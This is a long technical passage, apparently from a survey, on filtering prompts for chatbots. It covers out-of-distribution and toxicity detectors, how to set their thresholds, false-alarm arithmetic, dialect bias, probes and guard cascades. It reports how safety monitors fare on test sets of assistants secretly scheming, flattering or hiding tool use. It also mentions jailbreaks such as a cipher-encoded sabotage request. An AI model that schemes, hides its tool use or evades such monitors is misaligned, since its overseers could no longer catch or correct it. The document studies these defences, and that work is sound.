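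Because the detector runs before the model generates any text, even a perfect estimate of the risk would be an average over possible continuations and could not predict whether a particular one would be toxic. At the 4.2% rate that Surana and colleagues measured, blocking a typical non-toxic prompt would prevent about 23 harmless continuations for every toxic one.

In three of the seven test sets that Feng and colleagues built, the prompts come from the same source as the training data, and only the assistant's responses are abnormal: extremely flattering, controlling or secretly scheming. A detector that reads only the prompts would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on these sets, so catching the failures requires a detector that also reads the response.

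## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

To use an OOD score as a filter, a developer has to choose the score at which the detector starts flagging prompts. This requires only safe prompts. The developer scores a set of safe prompts that were not used to fit the detector and picks the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. With 1,000 such prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

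If later safe prompts come from the same source, the expected false-positive rate is 10/1,001, or just under 1%, however the scores are distributed. The actual rate depends on which prompts the developer set aside. It has a 95% chance of being between 0.5% and 1.7% with 1,000 prompts, and between 0.8% and 1.2% with 10,000. A sample of 1,000 is too small for a limit of 0.1%, because a single prompt would determine the threshold.

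This method controls false alarms but gives no information about recall. FPR@95 instead fixes recall at 95% and measures the false alarm rate. Finding its threshold requires a sample of toxic prompts, so a developer who has only safe prompts could choose that threshold only by chance.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A developer who can accept 1% false alarms needs to know the recall at that rate. AUROC instead averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that this range includes many rates no real alarm would use. Recall at false-positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

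Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false-positive rate. Suppose detector A gives 3% of safe prompts higher scores than any toxic prompt and ranks all the others correctly, so its AUROC is 0.97. Suppose detector B scores 94% of toxic prompts above every safe one and ranks the remaining 6% at random, so its AUROC is also 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.97. At a 1% false-positive rate, A catches no toxic prompts and B catches at least 94% of them. An OOD detector could easily resemble A if a few percent of safe prompts are in a language or style that its reference set lacks.

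Real monitors show a milder version of this. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows results for versions of the requests that imply the harmful aim without stating it. The two probes and Latent Guard use the target model's activations, and the others use only the text.

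| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% |

The monitor that caught the most has only the fourth-highest AUROC. Latent Guard caught slightly more than the linear probe, although its AUROC is 0.08 lower.

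### The arithmetic of rare toxic prompts

Let π be the toxic share of all prompts, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F ).

Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are toxic. A detector that catches 95% of the 1,000 toxic prompts raises 950 true alarms. If it also flags 17% of the 99,000 safe prompts, the rate published for T3 on RealToxicityPrompts, it raises 16,830 false alarms, and about one flag in 19 is correct. If it flags 2% of the safe prompts, roughly T3's rate on OffensEval, it raises 1,980 false alarms, and about one flag in three is correct.

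The results are much better when 7.1% of prompts are toxic, as in a dataset of real chatbot prompts called ToxicChat:

| Toxic share | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 950 | 16,830 | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 7.1% | 17% | 6,745 | 15,793 | 30% |
| 7.1% | 2% | 6,745 | 1,858 | 78% |

These calculations take T3's published rates at face value. They are probably miss rates at 5% false alarms. If so, and if 1% of 100,000 prompts were toxic, T3 would raise 830 true alarms at the RealToxicityPrompts rate and 980 at the OffensEval rate, with 4,950 false alarms in both cases. Precision would be 14% and 17%. The OffensEval result would be hardly better for the people running the filter, because the number of false alarms would not change.

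*Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same problem for internet censors. When a censor's false-positive rate is similar to or higher than the share of traffic it is looking for, much or nearly all of what it blocks is innocent. If 1% of prompts are toxic and a detector's recall is 95%, its false-positive rate has to be about 0.96% for half its flags to be correct.

### How common toxic prompts are in real traffic

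The 7.1% figure comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*. They sampled opening prompts that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna between March 30 and April 12, 2023, and removed noisy and non-English ones. Four researchers labelled the prompts, except those with very low Perspective scores, which they counted as non-toxic. Of the 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were toxic, close to the 7.22% in a trial in which people labelled all 720 prompts.

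In ToxicChat, "toxic" has a broader meaning than in most research on OOD detectors, and includes polite requests for offensive content and attempts to trick the chatbot into producing it. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts. If Perspective's scores defined toxicity, about 0.2% of ToxicChat's prompts would count as toxic.

In the first version of WildChat, which ran from April 2023 to May 2024, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of user messages and the Detoxify classifier flagged 8.12%. At least one flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one had flagged and found that most were toxic, so 10.46% may be closer to the truth. But 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's service flagged were sexual. Messages that it flagged only for other reasons, such as hate or threats, made up about 0.7% of the total,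 so 1% is a reasonable base rate to assume for a filter aimed at abuse.

An extended version of WildChat runs to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the dataset's publishers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations and kept 3.20 million, which makes the toxic share 32%. This figure is not comparable with the share of toxic messages, because it is based on whole conversations and the dataset contains many repeated queries.

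In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly up to October 2025. People may avoid sharing embarrassing conversations, so figures based on this collection could be too low.

| Messages | Period | OpenAI moderation | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| ShareChat, all platforms | April 2023 to October 2025 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
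| ShareChat, Grok only | as above | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| ShareChat, Perplexity only | as above | 1.3% | 2.8% |

In another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zhao and colleagues found a share of 3.1% in a sample of 1,000 conversations. Those came from sessions where people tested and compared models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such sessions contain many adversarial and explicit prompts early on. The companies that run the largest chatbots have better data, but a researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* says no independent source can corroborate their reports.

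Instruction datasets contain far less toxic text. OpenAI's service flagged 0.01% of user messages in Alpaca, none in Dolly and 0.53% in OpenAssistant. The main text of the T3 paper lists these three sources for its reference set. They are suitable for defining "safe", but real traffic is much more varied, so a threshold set on them may not give the intended false-positive rate in practice.

### Recall at very low false-positive rates

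In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) made an early case for judging detectors by recall at very low false-positive rates. They considered even a 5% rate unacceptable because most prompts are harmless, so wrongly flagging 5% of them would deny service to many users.

Their detector, MULI, uses numbers that a chatbot computes anyway: the probability of each token that could begin its reply. Models trained to refuse harmful requests give words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" a higher probability after a toxic prompt, even when they go on to answer it. Hu and colleagues first tried generating 100 replies per prompt and counting the refusals, but this was too slow for live use. MULI needs only the first token's probabilities:

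s(x) = b + Σₜ wₜ · norm( log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ) ),

where pₜ is the probability that the reply begins with token t, and "norm" rescales each token's values to a standard mean and spread. Training learns the weights wₜ and pushes most of them close to zero. It used 4,698 safe and 384 toxic prompts from ToxicChat, so MULI is a trained classifier and not an OOD detector.

The table shows recall on other prompts from ToxicChat, with Llama 2 as the chatbot. The last column applies MULI's results to 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are toxic.

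| False-positive rate | MULI | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | MULI's true and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 983 and 9,900 |
| 1% | 81.2% | 49.7% | 39.0% | 812 and 990 |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 425 and 99 |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, the three systems look similar. At 0.1%, MULI catches eight times as many toxic prompts as Llama Guard, and about four in five of its flags would be correct, but it misses more than half of the toxic prompts.

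The test contained only 4,721 safe prompts, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% amounts to four or five false alarms, and a few different prompts could noticeably change the result. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, its recall on ToxicChat at the 0.1% rate fell to 33%. Their version built on GPT-2, which was not trained to refuse requests, still caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at that rate, so some of the information in the first token's probabilities is probably about the prompt's topic or wording rather than a tendency to refuse.

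Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on harmful and harmless requests with new wording. Their detector used activations from the position just before the reply, where MULI's probabilities also come from. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals, the detector caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%.

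The gain was largest for the detectors that most closely tracked whether the model refused. Part of the gain came from refusals in unusual words, which the automatic check had counted as answers. A detector that measures the model's tendency to refuse cannot catch a request that the model has no tendency to refuse. Activations from the end of the user's message were less closely related to refusal, but classifiers trained on them did no better than classifiers trained on ordinary text embeddings.

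Karne found the same weakness in guard models that read only the text. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the indirectly worded requests that the target model refused, but only 26% of those the target model answered. Raising the allowed false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10% narrowed this gap but did not close it. Training the guard on several wordings of each request helped more, raising recall on the answered requests from 24% to 89%.

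Filters for narrow topics can flag very little traffic in deployment. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's filter for requests about weapons of mass destruction flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Toxicity is a much broader category, and the boundary between toxic and crude prompts is less clear.

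### Who gets flagged by mistake

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 5% of safe prompts are in a dialect that the reference set lacks, and a detector flags 20% of those and 1.05% of the rest. The overall rate is 2%, but half of all false alarms come from that 5% of prompts.

Perplexity scores probably disadvantage some dialects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on the model Gopher, measured perplexity on tweets whose language is associated with African American or white users. Perplexity was higher for the African American tweets at every model size, and larger models did not close the gap. The two sets of tweets may also have differed in topic. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) controlled for this by pairing texts in African American English with mainstream English versions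 of the same content. The African American English versions were still generally harder for models to predict, especially the verb phrases.

Newer models still show some of this preference. In one example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred to continue a text beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes" in mainstream English. Social class has a similar effect. *Classist Tools* (2024) found higher perplexity for the speech of lower-class people, including within US-based shows.

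A moderate gap between two groups' average scores can produce a large gap in their false alarm rates. Suppose safe prompts have normally distributed scores, and those in one dialect average one standard deviation higher than the others. A threshold that flags 1% of the other safe prompts then flags 9% of those in the dialect. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of the others flags 1.8% of those in the dialect, which reduces false alarms overall but doubles the ratio between the groups.

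The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) lists research in which trained toxicity classifiers labelled text in African American English as hate speech more often than other text. An OOD detector's reference set can inherit such errors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training corpora.

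Nobody appears to have published a direct test of OOD prompt detectors on dialect. The closest evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, which also rely on a standard of normal human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) set the thresholds of eight such detectors to flag 5% of informal human writing. The four strongest then flagged between 71% and 98% of formal essays by native speakers. With thresholds set by a different method, dialect text was among the least affected. But *BAID* (2025) found that AI-text detectors penalised dialectal and informal English. Which writers are wrongly flagged evidently depends on the detector and on the text used to set its threshold, so a developer cannot assume that formal writing is safe from false alarms.

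The false alarm rate depends on topic as well as dialect, even for trained guards. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. An earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a harder one, so specialists asking difficult questions would have met far more false alarms than students asking easy ones.

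Detectors seem likely to make similar errors with people who use reclaimed slurs, such as a gay man who jokingly applies one to himself, and with people who describe abuse. If a woman quotes her husband's threats and asks how to get a restraining order, her message will be unlike most of a reference set of recipes and programming questions, and the threats may make it resemble a toxic prompt. No published test of OOD detectors seems to measure false alarms in either case. Among the safe prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI gave its highest toxicity score to a request for a romantic story about a paralysed lesbian character. One example does not establish a pattern, and Hu and colleagues say they did not test MULI across demographic groups.

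### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to broaden the reference set. Adding a few examples greatly reduced false alarms on Swahili text, and the same might work for a dialect. Good examples can be hard to find, though. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) showed that tools for identifying a text's language did worse on tweets in African American English, even when comparing tweets of the same length, so a search for English text can miss some of the dialect. Generating the dialect artificially is easier, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which synthetic versions understated the effects of real dialect.

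The examples also have to be safe, and whoever selects them may repeat the errors of existing classifiers. For instance, if the tools that flagged toxic conversations in the extended WildChat were biased against a dialect, the dataset's public version will contain too little of that dialect. Adding dialects to the examples also makes toxic prompts in those dialects look more normal.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each group, so that no group's false-positive rate exceeds the limit. This requires enough data from every group. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not claim to control the rate within groups because several of its groups were too small. A developer aiming for a 1% rate needs about 1,000 safe prompts from each dialect to get a rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. The system must then identify the dialect of each new prompt, which it will sometimes get wrong.

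Separate thresholds also reduce recall. In the example with normally distributed scores, the dialect's threshold would have to rise by one standard deviation to bring its false alarms down to 1%. More abuse written in that dialect would get through, and some of it would target people who speak it. Another approach is to train a classifier to detect dialect as well as social bias. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trained one model to do both, which improved on the best earlier method for four of five aspects of bias. The training required labelled examples of bias, which OOD detection is supposed to avoid.

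A system could send a prompt flagged as unusual to a person instead of refusing it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* suggests using OOD detection to recognise text related to minority groups, for which a toxicity classifier may be unreliable, and changing how the system treats that text.

Review time depends on the false-positive rate. If a reviewer needs half a minute per flag, the example with 1% toxic prompts and a 17% false-positive rate takes 148 hours for every 100,000 prompts. At a 2% rate, it takes 24 hours. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that helps reviewers with limited time by ranking the likely false alarms first. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, the method found a third more false ones than an earlier method did. It was tested on monitors for AI agents, and most false alarms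 would still go unchecked at that 5% limit.

Review also comes too late for someone whose question the system has already blocked, and it means a stranger reads the message. Either could harm the woman asking about a restraining order.

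## Using an OOD score in a deployed guard

A flag from an OOD detector means the prompt is unlike those in the reference set. The prompt may still be harmless, and the model may answer it well. How a developer should handle the flag depends on how often unfamiliar prompts in that system turn out to be harmful or get bad answers.

Machine translation is well suited to measuring this because researchers can score each output against a human translation. In *RainProof*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo put OOD detectors in front of translation models and set each threshold to let through at least 80% of familiar sentences. They scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows their results for the Mahalanobis distance.

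| Unfamiliar texts | BLEU on familiar texts | BLEU on unfamiliar texts | Unfamiliar texts removed | Overall BLEU before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subject or style | 46.9 | 43.3 | 63% | 46.2 and 45.4 |
| New but related language | 60.5 | 18.3 | 60% | 50.1 and 55.3 |

Filtering out unfamiliar text helped when a translation model received the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, because the model translated those sentences badly. When only the subject was new, the model could translate most of the rejected texts, and filtering slightly lowered the average translation quality. The detector removed about the same share of unfamiliar text in both cases.

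Filtering by another score, based on the model's confidence in its most likely next word, substantially lowered the average translation quality. Among the texts on new subjects, those that passed this filter had an average BLEU of 33.4, compared with 43.3 for all of them. The filter had mostly rejected texts that the model translated well and kept ones it translated badly.

Prompts unfamiliar to a chatbot could resemble either case. A question about an obscure hobby is like a text on a new subject, since the model can probably answer it. The developer can find out which case applies by having people judge the model's answers to a sample of flagged prompts.

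### Adding an OOD score to a guard model

Feng and colleagues combined the OOD score with the score of a guard model:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

The weight λ puts the two scores on a comparable scale, because Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100 while the guard's scores were much smaller. With a λ of 0.1 and a threshold of 7, a conversation with a guard score of −2 passes at a distance of 60 (total 4) but not at 95 (total 7.5). If the guard is more confident that the conversation is safe and scores it −5, the conversation passes even at 95.

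Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The method therefore uses labelled examples of harm both to train the guard and to set λ.

The guard was trained on 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each result was. The test sets consisted of the seven kinds of failure missing from this data. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 2,160 safe, in-distribution conversations, or about 22.

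The table shows recall for a guard built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The OOD score in the last column is the average of normalised perplexity and Mahalanobis scores.

| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Secret scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
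| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without the familiar set | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar set, as do Feng and colleagues' averages for their other detectors. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall is lower, but the gain is 7.9 percentage points instead of 6.9.

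Nearly all of the gain comes from four sets. Recall stayed below 3% on the other three, so the detectors did not solve the problem of failures new to the guard. Combining detectors can also hide a useful signal. With the Mahalanobis distance alone, the guard caught 8.5% of the conversations with hidden tool use, but adding perplexity cut this to 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard with OOD detection can match a guard 20 times larger. This is true of their Qwen models but not their Gemma models. On the seven unfamiliar sets, the smallest Qwen guard with both scores averaged 29.9%, and the largest Qwen guard alone averaged 28.5%. The corresponding Gemma averages were 27.4% and 32.9%.

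### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. The table compares each method's recall with its false alarms on the 500 harmless Swahili conversations:

| Added to the guard | Average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| A language model's rating of its own certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
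| Perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference set | about 38% | 7.6% |

Perplexity provided more than half of the full gain and caused far fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the 20 Swahili examples did not reduce recall, but this fix works only for kinds of text the developer has already noticed. The false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in another unfamiliar language might again start near 98%.

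A developer could also catch more failures by lowering the guard's own threshold. When Feng and colleagues let the guard flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its published average rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. That is close to the 45.7% it reached at 1% with both OOD scores added. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the average only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

Suppose an application receives 100,000 harmless prompts, of which 5% are as unfamiliar as the Swahili text. The table shows the expected false alarms, assuming that the guard alone still flags none of the unfamiliar prompts at the looser threshold:

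| Setup | False alarms on familiar prompts | False alarms on unfamiliar prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone, at 1% | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Guard alone, at 2% | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Guard with both OOD scores, at 1% | 950 | 4,890 | 5,840 |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance and 20 added examples, at 1% | 950 | 380 | 1,330 |

With similar recall, the looser guard raises a third as many false alarms as the guard with both OOD scores. The two setups raise equally many false alarms when about 1% of harmless prompts are this unfamiliar. With the 20 added examples, the Mahalanobis distance raises fewer false alarms than the looser guard. An OOD score is therefore most useful to a developer who keeps its reference set up to date.

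### How much of this applies to toxic prompts

None of the seven unfamiliar sets covers ordinary insults or hate speech. The familiar unsafe set comes closer, with one conversation in which the user asks which countries have less intelligent people and the assistant lists countries by average IQ. The guard caught 90.8% of this set, and adding the OOD scores caught about two more conversations out of 784. A guard trained on toxic prompts should gain similarly little from OOD scores on the kinds of toxicity it was trained on.

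The benefit should be larger for abuse that is missing from the guard's training data and also looks unusual. The jailbreaks had both properties. One of them encodes a request to sabotage an aircraft in a simple letter-substitution cipher. A new insult made from ordinary words would also be missing from the training data, but an OOD detector might not flag it.

The false alarms carry over more directly because they come from harmless text and do not depend on the kind of harm the guard is meant to detect.

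### Scoring the response as well as the prompt

Some prompts are ambiguous until the model answers. A question about how to kill a child could be about violence or about stopping a child process on a computer, and a reply full of system commands would show that it was about the process. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores each prompt together with the model's response.

The developer starts with a label, such as "toxic". The language model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that do not, each containing a randomly chosen common word for variety. It then answers all of them. An encoder turns each prompt and response into two vectors and joins them into one, z. PROOD fits one Gaussian to the examples that match the label and another to the rest, then computes

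Λ(z) = log p₊(z) − log p₋(z),

where p₊ is the density for matching examples and p₋ the density for the others.

This estimates the ideal likelihood ratio. Synthetic toxic text supplies the numerator, which a detector trained only on safe text lacks. PROOD works more like a classifier trained on artificial examples, though Tint calls it an OOD detector. Its developer has to name each kind of harm in advance, which Tint acknowledges as a limitation.

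PROOD also simplifies its Gaussians by keeping only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response. A full covariance matrix would have over 8 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples, and a version that used one scored zero on every benchmark.

Tint tested it on OR-Bench, the benchmark with risky-sounding safe prompts, using 100 toxic and 100 safe prompts from each of ten categories.

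| System | Macro-F1 on OR-Bench |
|---|---|
| PROOD | 0.927 |
| GPT-4 | 0.911 |
| COOD, an earlier detector, scoring prompts only | 0.891 |
| Cosine distance to synthetic examples | 0.744 |
| LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters | 0.691 |

The gap between PROOD and GPT-4 on 2,000 prompts is close to what chance could produce, and GPT-4 is an old model. The score of 0.927 corresponds to errors on about 7% of the toxic prompts and 7% of the safe ones. If 1% of prompts were toxic and the safe ones were all as difficult as these, about one in nine flagged prompts would actually be toxic, though ordinary safe prompts should cause fewer false alarms.

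It is hard to tell how much the response contributes because Tint did not test PROOD without it. One variant appears to apply COOD's scoring rule to prompts and responses together, and it scored 0.912, compared with 0.891 for COOD on prompts alone. On AdvBench, a set of adversarial requests, the scores were 0.922 and 0.871. The response seems to help more when an attacker has disguised the prompt, so the larger gain is less relevant to plain insults.

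Waiting for a response takes time, so PROOD updates its score after each new token. It stops scoring once the probability of a match goes above 99% or below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it treats the prompt as safe. A safe response can continue from the tokens already generated, so little computation is wasted. But a reply that begins politely and turns abusive after 20 tokens would get through.

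### Adjusting the model while it writes

CAP-TTA, a debiasing method from Shen and colleagues, corrects the model instead of stopping it. When a segment of a story scores as too toxic, CAP-TTA updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights that resets for each new prompt.

Each update pushes the model towards a few safe texts in ten steps of the form

φ_new = φ − α · P₀ · g,

where φ stands for the adapter's weights, g for the gradient computed on the safe texts, and α for the step size. P₀ is a list of scaling factors that Shen and colleagues compute in advance. It makes the steps smaller for weights that strongly affect the model's output, which keeps a few updates from damaging the writing.

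CAP-TTA triggers updates with a committee of toxicity classifiers rather than an OOD score, although Shen and colleagues describe the problem as one of unfamiliar prompts. Whether a segment causes an update depends on how toxic the classifiers rate it, not on how unusual it is. The results therefore do not show that detecting unfamiliar prompts reduces bias.

The improvement was also very small. Mean bias on toxic prompts fell from 0.452 to 0.443, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.19. If each average covers 300 independent stories, the difference is about 0.6 standard errors. Other settings did not produce a consistent trend:

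| Setting | Segments that triggered an update | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | none | 0.452 |
| Trigger threshold of 0.3 | 26% | 0.443 |
| Trigger threshold of 0.25 | 49% | 0.469 |
| Trigger threshold of 0.2 | 87% | 0.456 |
| Update after every segment | 100% | 0.456 |

Two lower thresholds and constant updating all did worse than no updates, which would be surprising if the updates reliably reduced bias. A version with different update settings reached 0.437, the same as a model that reviews its own output, and produced more fluent text than that model.

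In the human evaluation, a story counted as biased if at least three of five annotators said it was. By this standard, 2 of 20 stories from CAP-TTA were biased, compared with 3 of 20 each from the original model and the self-correcting one. A difference of one story is not evidence of an improvement, and the annotators agreed only moderately.

CAP-TTA's updates take 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 5 for standard optimisers, but they still slow the system down. In tests with stories of the usual length, total time rose from 6.6 seconds to about 10.

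### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

A developer who has labelled examples can train a small classifier, or probe, on the same activations that many OOD detectors use. The probe learns from the labels which differences matter.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained such classifiers on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The classifier had 12.6 million parameters and ran in less than a millisecond. On AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled conversations, its F1 was 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, where T3 did poorly, the classifier's F1 was 82.7%, behind WildGuard at 84.4% and the best guard at 89.9%.

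The comparison probably favours the small classifier. Khatri and colleagues apparently trained it on examples from each benchmark, and they took the guards' results from other papers. Even so, a classifier this small is competitive on data similar to its training data.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) gave their detector a harder test by training it on one dataset and also testing it on others. The detector measures how closely a prompt's activations at each layer of a model align with a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts. A classifier with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt using seven features of how this alignment changes from layer to layer.

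With the best of four underlying models, it averaged an F1 of 89.3 across eight benchmarks, slightly above the best guard's 87.8. It trailed that guard most on ToxicChat (74.6 against 78.9) and OpenAI's moderation benchmark (73.1 against 81.5). With other underlying models, its ToxicChat score was as low as 62.7.

Social stereotypes gave an especially weak signal. Their alignment with harm became clear around layer 19, compared with layer 7 for jailbreaks, and rose in only 58% of the steps from one layer to the next, compared with 83% for jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that subtle harms align poorly with a single direction. Labels evidently help less with politely worded bias than with explicit requests for harm.

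Their detector needs relatively few labels. With Llama 3.1, its F1 was 79.6 after training on 100 examples per class, 84.1 with 1,000 and 86.3 with the full set. This weakens one argument for learning only from safe text, since many developers could collect a few hundred toxic prompts.

Probes can also perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging over tokens diluted the signal, as it does with a slur in a long prompt, so the researchers tried designs that use the highest-scoring token or short window.

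Cunningham and colleagues use linear probes to check a reply while the model is writing it. They smooth the score over neighbouring tokens, so the system acts only when the probe predicts harm consistently. Smoothing helps prevent a single alarming word from triggering the system, but using the maximum token score works better when the harmful part of a long prompt is short.

Developers also need to check a probe's threshold on their own traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that probes can inherit biases from the underlying model, so their error rates may differ between demographic groups.

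A probe or guard trained on labelled examples is the better first choice for toxicity that a developer can already describe. An OOD score is more useful as an addition for inputs those examples do not cover.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

Blocking a prompt just for being unusual is reasonable if the application has a narrow purpose and a mistaken refusal does little harm. An assistant for booking flights can reply that it only handles bookings, without accusing anyone of abuse. Blocking takes almost no computing power, but it can turn away many harmless prompts. In the example with 100,000 harmless prompts, a general assistant that blocked everything flagged by the guard with both OOD scores would refuse 5,840 of them, including nearly all of the unfamiliar ones.

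Blocking a prompt is easier to justify when the guard gives it a high toxicity score than when the prompt is merely unusual. The weighted sum of the toxicity and OOD scores doesn't distinguish these cases, so the system should also keep the two scores separately.

For a general assistant, the best use of an OOD flag is usually to have a more capable model check the prompt. Checking only the 5,840 flagged prompts would take about 6% as many calls as checking all 100,000. The second model can pass most of the harmless ones, so the users who wrote them would notice only a short delay.

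Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement, called a cascade. The probe passes prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a language model classifies the rest. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. One version of the cascade outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

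The cascade built by Kramár and colleagues escalates a prompt when the probe is uncertain. A probe can also be confident but wrong about an unfamiliar prompt, so a high OOD score would be a sensible second reason to escalate. They did not test this, and they studied cyberattacks rather than toxicity.

The second model must be able to recognise what the guard missed, so sending the prompt back to the same guard would achieve nothing. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the OOD scores caught extra failures, which added 8 percentage points to recall. If a better model recognised 80% of those failures, about 6 of the 8 points would remain.

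The amount of extra computation also depends on the detector. Computing a Mahalanobis distance from the guard's own activations adds very little, and Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo measured about 3 milliseconds per input for their version. Computing perplexity requires another fine-tuned language model to read the whole conversation. A guard model adds 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, according to figures that Khatri and colleagues cite. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the total cost.

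*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that text monitors can inspect a finished reply before the user sees it or an agent acts on it. This advantage can justify their expense. The paper also notes that checking activations at every token is practical only if the developer builds the probes into the software that runs the model.

Logging a prompt for review without blocking it makes sense when one missed case, such as an insult typed to a private assistant, does little damage. Developers can also use the logs to find gaps in the reference set, such as a missing language.

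Reviewing all 5,840 flags at half a minute each would take about 49 hours, so most developers would review a sample. Reviewers also have to confirm that a prompt is harmless before adding it, because people could otherwise make abuse look normal by sending a lot of it. Stored prompts and activations may both contain private information. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* recommends access controls and limited retention for stored activations.

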